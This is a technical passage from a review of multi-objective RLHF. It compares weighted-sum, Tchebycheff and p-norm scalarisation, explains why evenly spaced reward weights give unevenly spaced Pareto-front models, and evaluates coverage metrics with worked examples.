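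Real language models read their earlier tokens and have billions of parameters, so one could probably closely imitate a mixture of two of its own fine-tuned versions, but there is no proof that it always can. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, object that the convexity result relies on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. For non-convex problems, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set the more modest target of finding Pareto-stationary policies, where no small change improves every objective at once. If one network cannot represent the mixture, a developer can still train both models and choose one at random for each conversation.

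Unfinished training is a more practical concern, because the convexity result describes optimal policies. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that adjusting the weights during training often produced better fronts than keeping them fixed. However, they tested only three fixed weightings and built their fronts from checkpoints saved during training, on average after about 60 to 72 steps. In one of their two sets of experiments, they also left out the KL penalty that makes each optimum unique. Their results are evidence that training with fixed weights is slower or gets stuck, but they do not show that fully trained models with fixed weights would miss part of the front.

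In one example from Lu and Jiang's experiments, training with a fixed weighted sum ended at an extreme. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise news articles, with rewards that included coverage of the article and faithfulness to it. Its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose, while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Lu and Jiang offer two explanations for such results. First, a small training step raises a reward only if responses with a high weighted sum also tend to score well on that reward. Easy rewards can dominate the sum, so that a harder reward stagnates or falls. This explanation did not predict the collapse in coverage, however, because summaries with a high weighted sum almost always tended to have better coverage too. They therefore suggest that training can also stall near a poor solution that favours the easy rewards, particularly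 when the model rarely writes the best response.

### Average rewards and single responses

Even with perfect training, average rewards may not be the right thing to maximise. In the three-response example, a policy that chooses at random between (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal probability, has better averages than one that always gives the (0.4, 0.4) response. But each user of the first policy gets a response that scores 0 on one quality.

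A weighted sum cannot express this concern, since weighting before or after averaging gives the same result. With a nonlinear function, the order matters. Suppose that a response is only as good as the lower of its two rewards:

| Policy | Average rewards | Lower of the two averages | Average of each response's lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice between the ends | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
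| Always the middle response | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The random policy scores higher if we apply the function to the average rewards, but the middle response scores higher if we apply it to each response's rewards before averaging. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies the second case, known as the expected scalarised return.

Averaging rewards over different prompts is easier to defend than averaging them over a random choice between extreme responses to the same prompt. An assistant that explains a recipe fully and refuses to help with a weapon is behaving sensibly, although each response may score badly on one of the rewards. But someone who asks which animals they can hunt for fun is probably better served by a list with legal advice than by an even chance of a bare list or a refusal. A weighted sum can therefore reach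 the whole front of average rewards and still miss the response that most users would choose.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation (named after the mathematician also known as Chebyshev) can select points in a dent. It starts from an ideal point, (z₁, z₂), usually the highest value of each reward taken separately, and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

max{ w(z₁ − r₁), (1 − w)(z₂ − r₂) }

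With the ideal point (1, 1) and equal weights, each end falls short by 1 on one reward, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. The middle point falls short by 0.6 on both rewards, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3. The middle point is best for any w between 0.375 and 0.625, and one of the ends is best outside that range.

The Tchebycheff method also helps when the front is straight. If policies can randomise and the formula is applied to their average rewards, each w selects the point (w, 1 − w) on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A weighted sum selects only the ends of the line, except when the weights are equal and all its points tie. Qiu and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Tchebycheff weights give better control, even where a weighted sum can in theory reach every point. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*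 (2026) confirms that the solutions from such nonlinear methods still lie on the same front. With two objectives, the optimum is a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two.

One drawback is that only the larger shortfall counts. With equal weights, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7) tie, although the second dominates the first. The direction of training also changes abruptly whenever the two weighted shortfalls cross. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation avoids both problems by replacing the maximum with

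τ log[ exp(w(z₁ − r₁)/τ) + exp((1 − w)(z₂ − r₂)/τ) ]

In the smooth formula, both shortfalls always count, but the larger one counts more. The parameter τ controls the amount of smoothing. For two objectives, *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) puts the smooth value within τ log 2 of the original, or 0.07 at τ = 0.1. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula approaches a weighted sum as τ grows. With equal weights and τ = 0.1, the middle of the three points scores 0.37 and the ends 0.50, so the middle still wins with the lower score. With τ = 1, the middle scores 0.99 and the ends 0.97, so the method misses the dent, as a weighted sum does.

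*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proved that, when the achievable set is convex, the smooth version has one best pair of rewards for each weight, this pair moves continuously with the weight, and every point on the front can be reached with some weight. The paper's algorithm had the best average rank among recent methods on eight standard reinforcement learning tasks, none of which involved a language model. The ranking measured how much of the reward space each method's policies dominated. On fronts that are not convex, *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective policies, found the smooth version more robust than weighted sums, but still limited where the front also had breaks.

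### p-norm aggregation

Another family of functions runs from the weighted sum to the worst reward. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply it to RLHF. With two rewards, the p-norm is

(w r₁^p + (1 − w) r₂^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

At p = 1, the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. Lower values of p favour balanced rewards, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lower of the two rewards. With equal weights and p = 0.5, the two ends each score 0.25 and the middle point scores 0.4. The middle point scores higher than the ends for any p up to about 0.75.

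The formula needs positive rewards, and its result depends on where zero lies. This is awkward for learned reward models, which have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward in the example changes the scores at p = 0.5 to 1.46 for the ends and 1.40 for the middle, so the ends rank first. Xiong and Singh's theory removes the freedom to choose zero by fixing the average reward of a known baseline policy.

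They first define the p-norm for single responses, but their algorithm applies it to average rewards after subtracting the KL penalty. The algorithm sets a target region of average rewards that are good enough and repeatedly moves the policy towards it. Each move only requires maximising a weighted sum, with weights that depend on where the policy falls short. The idea comes from work by the mathematician David Blackwell on games with several payoffs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the approach's guarantees assume exact optimisation at each step, which training a neural network does not provide.

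### Tests on language models

Lu and Jiang directly compare smooth Tchebycheff and linear scalarisation in language models. They tested nine existing methods, mainly on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy under the weighted sum peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36. With the Tchebycheff method it ended at 0.44, a drop of at least 0.10 from its peak. Its responses were three to four times as long as those from the paper's own method, which ended at 0.42. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the Tchebycheff method improved all three objectives, while accuracy under the weighted sum fell by 0.20 from its peak.

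The Tchebycheff results come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. The experiments compare how the scores develop during training, not which parts of a front each method can reach. Because Lu and Jiang apply the formula to each response, the theorems about average rewards don't directly cover their results. The tests suggest that a nonlinear score can protect a difficult objective, but they don't show whether language models have unsupported points that matter.

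### Reaching points and spacing them

A method that can reach every point may still space its points unevenly. For Tchebycheff scalarisation, *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) describes the weight that leads to a given point as "specific but unknown". The same is true of a weighted sum on a convex front.

How evenly the points are spaced depends on the shape of the front. With weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, Tchebycheff scalarisation gives five evenly spaced points on the straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while a weighted sum gives the two ends and an arbitrary point at w = 0.5. If the front is instead a quarter of a circle bulging outwards between the same ends, both methods can reach every point. With the same weights, the longest gap between neighbouring points is then about 1.4 times the shortest for the weighted sum, but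 about 2.6 times for Tchebycheff scalarisation. Switching to a nonlinear method can therefore make the spacing worse, even when it reaches points that a weighted sum would miss.

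## Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced trade-offs

Engineers encountered uneven spacing long before language models were trained on several rewards. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) reports that evenly spaced weights are frequently observed to give unevenly spaced points, even on a convex front, where a weighted sum can reach every point. The paper explains that the weight determines the slope of the front at the chosen point, and equal steps in weight can move that point very unequal distances along the front.

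### Weight and slope

If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that falls by w/(1 − w) units of the second reward for every unit of the first. At the best point for that weight, the line just touches the front, so the front is equally steep there. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 therefore select the points where the steepness is 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4.

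Evenly spaced weights tend to produce models that cluster at the sharp bends of a front and leave gaps along its nearly straight stretches. Suppose that the steepness of one stretch rises only from 0.9 to 1.1. Only weights between 0.474 and 0.524 give models on that stretch, however long it is, so a developer who changes the weight in steps of 0.2 gets no model there. If the steepness instead rises from 0.25 to 4 within a short distance, as at a sharp bend, all the weights from 0.2 to 0.8 give nearly the same model.

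Das and Dennis illustrated this by assuming various shapes for the front, placing points evenly along each one, and working out which weights would produce those points. The weights were often very unevenly distributed.

Even a front that bends at a constant rate needs slightly uneven weights to give evenly spaced trade-offs. On a quarter of a circle, raising w from 0 to 0.25 turns the tangent line by 18 degrees, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees. Five models evenly spaced along the arc would need weights of 0, 0.293, 0.5, 0.707 and 1.

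For any smooth front, the distance travelled along the front per unit change in weight is R / (w² + (1 − w)²), where R is the radius of the circle that fits the front most closely at that point. The divisor stays between 0.5 and 1, so large differences in spacing come from R, which is small at a sharp bend and large on a nearly straight stretch.

### Traversal speed and the share of the front covered

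Jiang and colleagues call this distance per unit of weight the traversal speed. If F(w) is the point on the front that is optimal at weight w, the traversal speed v(w) is the length of the derivative dF/dw. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the arc length s(w), the distance along the front between the points for those two weights. Dividing by the length of the whole front gives the share covered so far:

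Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1)

As w goes from 0 to 1, the model moves from the end of the front that is best for the second reward to the other end, and Φ goes from 0 to 1. If Φ(0.5) = 0.02, the first half of the weight range covers only 2% of the front.

Evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points only if the speed is constant, in which case Φ(w) = w. Otherwise, a developer who wants to divide the front into N equal steps needs the weights at which Φ equals 1/N, 2/N and so on. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, SURF, estimates Φ to find these weights.

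### How fast the optimal policy moves

For a language model with a KL penalty, the speed follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp((w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂)/β) and then rescales. Take a single prompt and write d(y) = r₁(y) − r₂(y) for the difference between a response's two rewards. Differentiating the formula gives

dπ(y)/dw = π(y) · (d(y) − E[d]) / β

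Raising w therefore makes a response more probable if its d is above the policy's current average, and less probable if it is below. Multiplying both sides by either reward, rᵢ, and adding over all responses gives the change in that average reward:

dE[rᵢ]/dw = Cov(rᵢ, r₁ − r₂) / β

Cov is the covariance over responses sampled from the current policy. Subtracting the formula for r₂ from the one for r₁ shows that the gap between the two average rewards changes at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β.

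The speed along the front is simplest when both coordinates include the penalty, as in Jiang and colleagues' work. Call the coordinates F₁ and F₂, each an average reward minus the same penalty. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The penalty cancels in F₁ − F₂, so this difference also changes at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β.
2. The policy is already the best one for w, so a tiny change in it leaves the weighted sum w F₁ + (1 − w) F₂ unchanged. The changes in F₁ and F₂ must therefore be in the ratio (1 − w) to −w.
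3. Together, these two conditions make F₁ rise at the rate (1 − w) Var(r₁ − r₂)/β and F₂ fall at the rate w Var(r₁ − r₂)/β.

By Pythagoras, the traversal speed is

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β

The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance. The variance is large when the policy splits its probability between responses that score well on different rewards. It is close to zero when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, or on several with the same difference between the two rewards. If every possible response has the same difference, the weight has no effect.

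Developers often plot average rewards without subtracting the penalty, and raising the weight on a reward can lower its average. Suppose the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of r₁ with r₁ − r₂ is then 1 − 5 = −4, so the first reward's average falls as its weight rises. This happens because the second reward influences the policy most, and optimizing it also raises the first. Shifting weight away from the second reward weakens the combined reward relative to the KL penalty. F₁ still rises, because the penalty falls by more than the first reward's average does.

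### A gap in the middle

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the reference model gives equally often. With β = 0.1, the probability of the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(10 − 20w)). Evenly spaced weights give these policies:

| Weight w | Probability of the first response | Share of the front since the previous weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | – |
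| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.9975 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.2% |

The average rewards are p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of the first response, so the policies lie on a straight line and the distance between any two is proportional to their difference in p. The gap between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 contains 76% of the line and is about 314 times as long as the gap at either end. Subtracting the penalty from both rewards still leaves about 75% of the front in the middle gap.

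Six policies with evenly spaced trade-offs would need weights of about 0, 0.431, 0.480, 0.520, 0.569 and 1. The four intermediate weights all fall within a range of 0.14, so a developer who varied the weight in steps of 0.2 would miss them.

With β = 1, the longest gap is only 1.17 times the shortest, but the probability of the first response rises from 27% to 73%, so the models cover less than half of the original range.

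Sudden changes like this make weights hard to interpret. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, but finds that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce a model that doesn't behave as they intended. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the policy chooses the first response 99.3% of the time when its weight is 0.75.

A good compromise response can move the crowding to the middle. In the earlier three-response example about hunting, with β = 0.1, the model gives the compromise, a list of animals with legal advice, 98% of the time at w = 0.4 and 91% at w = 0.6. These two models are almost the same, so the gap between them is the shortest of the five. The longest gap, about 7.6 times as long, is between w = 0.6 and w = 0.8, where the model switches to the plain list. The compromise response creates a bend in the front,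 and a wide range of weights produces models near that bend.

### Many prompts

A model's average rewards are taken over many prompts. At a given weight, the point for every prompt moves in the same direction, because F₁ and F₂ change in the ratio (1 − w) to −w regardless of the responses. The speed for the whole model is therefore the average of the speeds for the individual prompts. Only the variance among responses to the same prompt affects this speed, so a large difference in rewards between a cooking question and a medical question does not increase it.

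Suppose each prompt has two responses, and switching from one to the other gains a on the first reward and loses b on the second. The two responses have equal weighted rewards when w a = (1 − w) b, so the policy switches near

w = b / (a + b)

If the reference model favors one response, the weight at which the two responses are equally likely shifts. In the two-response example above, if the reference model gives the second response 90% of the time instead of half, that weight moves from w = 0.5 to w = 0.61. The switch is gradual: raising the probability of the newly favored response from 12% to 88% takes a change in weight of 4β/(a + b).

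The spacing of the models therefore depends on how the switching weights are distributed across prompts. If nearly all prompts have the same ratio of loss to gain, those prompts switch at about the same weight, as in the two-response example. If the ratios vary, the prompts switch one after another as the weight changes. The table shows five invented prompts whose switching weights are evenly spread. The last column shows the effect of multiplying the first reward by ten.

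| Prompt | Gain in r₁ | Loss in r₂ | Switching weight | Switching weight with r₁ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

With a very small β and weights in steps of 0.2, exactly one prompt switches between each pair of neighbouring models. The longest gap is then only 1.28 times the shortest. After the change of scale, four prompts switch between w = 0 and w = 0.2, and the fifth switches between 0.4 and 0.6. The developer still trains six models but gets only three different ones: one at 0, one shared by 0.2 and 0.4, and one shared by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

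An even spread of switching weights requires some prompts where the gain and loss differ greatly in size. For a prompt to switch at w = 0.1, the gain must be nine times the loss, and at w = 0.9 the loss must be nine times the gain. If neither is ever more than three times the other, every prompt switches between 0.25 and 0.75. Weights below 0.25 then all give almost the same model, as do weights above 0.75, even though the rewards have similar scales.

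### Normally distributed rewards

Evenly spaced weights do give evenly spaced average rewards in one limiting case, when the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) across the reference model's responses. Multiplying the probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of the rewards then shifts the distribution without changing its variances or covariance, so each average reward changes at a constant rate as the weights change.

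If the penalty is included in both coordinates, the square root in the speed formula still varies. With six evenly spaced weights, the longest gap is 1.28 times the shortest, regardless of the rewards' standard deviations and the correlation between them.

The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation only when the trained model stays close to the reference model. If the rewards are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, putting all the weight on one of them raises its average by 1/β. With β = 1, that is one standard deviation, which is plausible. With β = 0.05, the value in Jiang and colleagues' summarisation runs, it is 20 standard deviations, and no realistic set of responses includes scores that high. As the model gets close to the best responses available, the reward variance shrinks and the model moves more slowly, as at both ends of the two-response example.

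### Rewards on different scales

Jiang and colleagues also work out Φ exactly for a simple problem with no language model. The designer chooses a single number, x, and each objective gets worse with the square of the distance from its own ideal value. They write the objectives as costs. As rewards, with the ideal values at 1 and 0 and the second reward ten times as sharply curved as the first, the objectives are

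r₁ = −(1 − x)² and r₂ = −10x²

The weighted sum is highest at x = w / (w + 10(1 − w)). At w = 0.5, x is only 0.09. The first reward has risen from −1 to −0.83 and the second has fallen from 0 to −0.08, but the front continues to (0, −10). Moving x towards 1 lowers the second reward much more than it raises the first, so x stays small until the first reward has a large weight.

The share of the front covered depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures, q, which is 10 here:

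Φ(w) = [H(z) + H(1/q)] / [H(q) + H(1/q)]

In this formula z = (qw − (1 − w)) / (w + q(1 − w)), and H(z) = z√(1 + z²) + asinh(z), where asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. At w = 0.5, z is 0.82 and H(z) is 1.80. Since H(0.1) = 0.20 and H(10) = 103.5, the share of the front covered by this weight is 2.00/103.7, or about 2%. The share is only 7% at w = 0.75, whereas the policy in the two-response example had covered 99% of its front at that weight. At w = 0.8 it is about 10%, so the last fifth of the weight range covers the other 90%. Six points evenly spaced along the front would need weights of 0, 0.882, 0.943, 0.971, 0.988 and 1.

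Most of this unevenness comes from the difference in scale, since the second reward varies by 10 along the front and the first by 1. Dividing the second reward by 10 before weighting makes x equal to w. The table compares the longest gap with the shortest for six evenly spaced weights, before and after this rescaling. Each column uses the same axes for both of its figures, so they can be compared.

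| Rewards in the weighted sum | Longest gap ÷ shortest, original axes | Longest gap ÷ shortest, rescaled axes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 22 |
| Rescaled | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Rescaling the rewards removes most of the unevenness on both the rescaled and the original axes. On the rescaled axes, the remaining factor of 1.3 comes from the square root √(w² + (1 − w)²). On the original axes, a factor of 6.7 remains because a step near the right-hand end of the front changes the second reward by several points.

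Rescaling cannot help when the rewards already have the same scale, as in the two-response example, where the longest gap was 314 times the shortest. It is also less exact for a language model than for this problem. The speed of movement along the front depends on the variance under the current policy, which changes with the weight, so equalising the scales at the start of training doesn't keep the speed constant.

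### More than two rewards

With three rewards, the possible weights fill a triangle and the front is a surface. Jiang and colleagues replace the traversal speed with the factor by which a small patch of the triangle grows or shrinks when mapped onto the front. Where this factor is high, an even grid of weights leaves large gaps between points on the surface.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three responses, each of which earns 1 on a different reward and 0 on the other two. The reference model gives all three equally often, and β = 0.1. Weights in steps of 0.2 have 21 combinations. In 18 of the resulting models, one response has a probability of at least 88%. The other three models split almost all the probability evenly between two responses. No model gives all three responses in similar proportions, although a weight of one third on each reward would make them equally likely.

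### Spacing in trained models

The unevenness in Jiang and colleagues' experiments varied greatly between tasks. In a simple simulated task where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, the longest gap between models at 11 evenly spaced weights was 1.75 times the shortest. In another, where the agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, the longest gap with 16 weights was about 17 times the shortest.

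For the six summarisation models, leaving the KL penalty out of the axes changes the ratio only from 5.9 to 6.0. Both ratios are far below the 314 in the two-response example, as expected when many prompts switch at different weights. However, some of the unevenness may come from unfinished training.

Chance can also affect the ratio a lot. In a task where an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, the ratio averaged 75 over eight repetitions, with a standard deviation of 97. If just two neighbouring models happen to land close together, the ratio becomes very large.

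## How coverage is measured and what even coverage is for

The gap ratio uses only the longest and shortest distances between neighbouring models, so it does not measure how good the models are. Researchers therefore report it alongside other measures, and the best set of models often depends on the measure used.

### Hypervolume

Each model covers a rectangle between its own pair of rewards and a fixed reference point. Hypervolume is the total area that a set of models covers, counting overlaps once. In the first table of six invented models, the four on the front were D (1, 8), C (5, 7), E (8, 5) and B (9, 1). With the reference point at (0, 0), going from left to right:

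1. D covers a strip 1 wide and 8 high, with an area of 8.
2. C adds a strip 4 wide and 7 high, with an area of 28.
3. E adds 3 × 5 = 15.
4. B adds 1 × 1 = 1.

The hypervolume is 52. Models A and F add nothing because other models dominate them.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give a formula for hypervolume with any number of rewards, and train several policies together to maximise it. For two policies, the formula adds the areas of their rectangles and subtracts the overlap. For K policies, it has 2^K − 1 terms, or 31 for five policies and over a million for 20.

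The hypervolume depends on the reference point. At (1, 1), the lowest value of each reward in the set, it is 36, and B and D no longer contribute to it. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst values observed across all its experiments. Lee and colleagues subtract a tenth of each reward's range from the worst values among all the methods they compare, so even the most extreme models contribute a little. Both choices depend on which methods are compared, so hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

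### Distance from the front, and its extent

Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest model, averaged over all the points. The reference front is a dense set of points that stands in for the true front. A lower IGD is better.

Nobody knows the true front of a language model, so Tan and colleagues pool the results of every method they tested and use those that no other result dominates as the reference front. This favours methods that supply many of the reference points, because their distance to those points is zero. Jiang and colleagues computed reference fronts of 101 or 201 points for their small simulated tasks, but left IGD out of their language-model experiment because a dense front would have required too much computation.

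Maximum spread measures how far apart the extremes are. It is the root mean square of each reward's range across the models, so models between the extremes don't affect it.

### Gap ratio and coefficient of variation

Two measures of spacing use the distances between neighbouring models when the models are ordered by weight. The gap ratio is the longest distance divided by the shortest, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean.

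For the earlier prompt with two possible responses, β = 0.1 and six evenly spaced weights, the five distances are 0.003, 0.165, 1.077, 0.165 and 0.003. The gap ratio, computed from the unrounded distances, is about 314. The mean is 0.283 and the standard deviation is 0.404, so the CV is 1.43. With five gaps, the CV cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when a single gap contains the whole front. The gap ratio has no upper limit, and halving one of the end gaps would double it but leave the CV at 1.43.

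Neither measure extends directly to three rewards, because points on a surface have no natural order.

### The worst-served preference

Lee and colleagues also measure how well a method serves each weight. For every weight on a grid, they generate responses from the model at that weight and use the same weight to compute the weighted sum of the average rewards. They call the lowest sum the minimum scalarised return, the difference between the highest and lowest sums the preference gap, and the average over the grid the inner product.

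In the two-response example, the weighted sums at the six weights are 1.00, 0.80, 0.58, 0.58, 0.80 and 1.00. The minimum scalarised return is 0.58, the preference gap is 0.42 and the inner product is 0.79. A model that ignored the weight and gave each response half the time would earn 0.5 at every weight, so its preference gap would be zero. That looks perfect, but even the best possible policies have a gap of 0.4. Lee and colleagues warn of this problem and read the preference gap together with the minimum return and the front.

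The minimum return also has a weakness, because a learned reward has no natural zero. Adding ten to the first reward raises the return at w = 1 by ten but leaves it unchanged at w = 0, so it can change which preference appears worst served. Comparing each return with the best achievable at the same weight would solve this, but requires knowing that best return.

Tan and colleagues use another measure of control, preference compliance. It is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the rewards, and it equals one when the rewards are proportional to the weights. However, maximising a weighted sum does not generally make them proportional. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the best policy in the two-response example earns rewards of about 0.002 and 0.998, so its compliance is below one even though it is the best policy for those weights.

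### Why one number is not enough

The table compares four sets of six models for the two-response prompt, using average rewards without the KL penalty. The last set is hypothetical, and each of its models earns half as much on both rewards as the corresponding model in the second set.

| Set of models | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | IGD | Maximum spread | Gap ratio | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
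| Evenly spaced weights, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 314 | 1.43 |
| Evenly spaced trade-offs | 0.40 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced weights, β = 1 | 0.41 | 2.87 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Half of both rewards | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The models trained with β = 1 cover less than half of the front, yet they have the highest hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0), because models at the very ends of the front then add almost nothing. When the reference point is (−1, −1), models at the ends add more, and the β = 1 models fall to third place.

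The last set is perfectly spaced but well below the front. Jiang and colleagues observed this in the task where an agent trades a treasure's value against travel time. Policies made by averaging the parameters of two trained policies had a gap ratio of 1.04 but were not on the front.

Hypervolume responds strongly to one huge gap but hardly at all to moderate crowding. On a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with models at both ends and N gaps between neighbours, the hypervolume from (0, 0) is

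1/2 − (1 + CV²) / (2N)

With five gaps, a CV of 0.2 lowers the hypervolume only from 0.400 to 0.396. In Jiang and colleagues' fishing and wood-collecting task, five methods had hypervolumes of 0.239 or 0.240, while their CVs ranged from 0.03 to 0.36. On a curved front, a gap's effect on hypervolume also depends on where the gap is. The area lost between two neighbouring points is roughly half the product of their differences on the two rewards, so a long gap lowers the hypervolume only slightly where one of the rewards barely changes.

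Coverage measures can rank methods differently, even when both measure spacing. In the treasure task, optimistic linear support, another way of choosing weights, had a worse gap ratio than evenly spaced weights (27 against 17) but a slightly better CV (0.99 against 1.09) and twice the hypervolume. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the method with the highest inner product of the five methods had the lowest hypervolume and the lowest minimum return.

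### Even on which axes?

Models that are evenly spaced on one pair of axes may be unevenly spaced on another. For example, if six points are evenly spaced along a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), multiplying the second reward by ten raises the gap ratio from 1 to 5.3 and the CV from 0 to 0.45. A set that is even on the new axes has a gap ratio of about 3 on the old ones. If the front is straight, rescaling multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the spacing stays even.

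Hypervolume is less sensitive to reward scale than IGD and maximum spread. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every set's hypervolume by ten if the reference point is scaled too, so the ranking stays the same. The same change can alter the ranking under IGD or maximum spread, which mostly reflect the reward with the larger numbers.

Jiang and colleagues measure distances without rescaling the rewards, which is reasonable if a one-point difference is comparable across rewards. For reward models trained on comparisons, equal distances along one reward represent equally noticeable differences, but not equally important ones.

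The KL penalty affects spacing too. With β = 1 in the two-response example, the middle gap is the longest when the axes show average rewards alone and the shortest when they include the penalty. The effect is small here, with gap ratios of 1.17 and 1.09, and it was also small for the summarisers. Leaving the penalty out makes more sense if the aim is to offer users a choice, because users experience the responses and not the penalty. However, average rewards alone count gains in full even when they come from exploiting a reward model's quirks.

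### Noise and imperfect reward models

Evaluation noise makes identical models appear some distance apart. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, two identical models tested on separate samples of 64 prompts will appear about 0.22 apart on average. Six evenly spaced models in the two-response example are only 0.28 apart, so this much noise would make their spacing almost impossible to judge. With 640 prompts per model, the false distance falls to 0.07. For their summarisers, Jiang and colleagues calculated the gap ratio within each batch of 64 prompts and then averaged the ratios, which leaves more noise than pooling all ten batches would. Testing all the models on the same prompts helps by removing the noise from differences in prompt difficulty.

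More prompts cannot correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing. Tan and colleagues trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a single reward. Their scores differed by about 2.3 points on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness reward models. When another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated their responses from 0 to 10, they differed by 2.2 points on helpfulness but only 0.2 on harmlessness. Models spaced evenly on the reward models' scores could therefore be spaced very differently on another judge's scores. Tan and colleagues name the lack of a standard evaluation as a main limitation of the field, since a good front may only reflect overfitting to the reward models.

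Scoring the same responses with reward models not used in training provides a partial check. When Lee and colleagues did this, their method still outperformed the others, but one competing method's front collapsed.

### Starting from the user's utility

Whether uneven coverage matters depends on how people will use the models. Roijers and colleagues contrast two ways of deciding which policies a method should produce. The axiomatic approach assumes from the start that the answer is the Pareto front. The utility-based approach, which they prefer, starts from the fact that someone eventually picks one policy and, perhaps unknowingly, combines several rewards into a single judgement of value. The utility function describes this judgement, and the right set of policies follows from what one can assume about that function and about which policies are allowed.

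*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) formally defines the goal as a coverage set. The set must contain at least one optimal policy for every utility function a user might have, and every policy in it must be optimal for some possible user. The set should also be as small as possible. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to tasks with a single reward, where users can still differ, for example in how much risk they accept.

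A coverage set does not need any particular spacing. If users can have any utility function that rises with both rewards, the set may have to include the whole front, which is usually infinite. If a developer can train only six models, some users will not get their best option, and which users miss out depends on how the models are spaced.

### Who gains from even spacing

The table shows what three users can get from the two-response prompt when they choose from the whole front, the models at evenly spaced weights with β = 0.1, or six evenly spaced models.

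| What the user wants | Whole front | Evenly spaced weights | Evenly spaced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum, with 0.7 on the first reward | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Highest first reward, with the second at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Highest value of the lower reward | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The first user gains nothing from even spacing. On a straight front, the two end models are enough for everyone with this kind of utility, so a gap ratio of 314 does them no harm.

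On a curved front, users who want a weighted sum of the rewards benefit from models in the middle. The natural measure for them is worst-case loss, which is the largest difference, over all weights, between the best weighted sum on the front and the best in the set. On the quarter circle, offering only the two ends gives a worst-case loss of 0.207. Adding a model halfway along reduces it to 0.058, and using six evenly spaced models reduces it to 0.011. Extra models help most where the front bends sharply. Evenly spaced weights also tend to put models there, so some of the crowding that looks like a fault on a plot is useful to these users.

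The users who have a threshold or care about the lower reward lose a lot from the gap in the middle. If they care only about averages, a developer can serve them without training another model, by choosing at random for each conversation between the two models on either side of the gap. But users who want consistent behaviour would still need a model trained for the middle.

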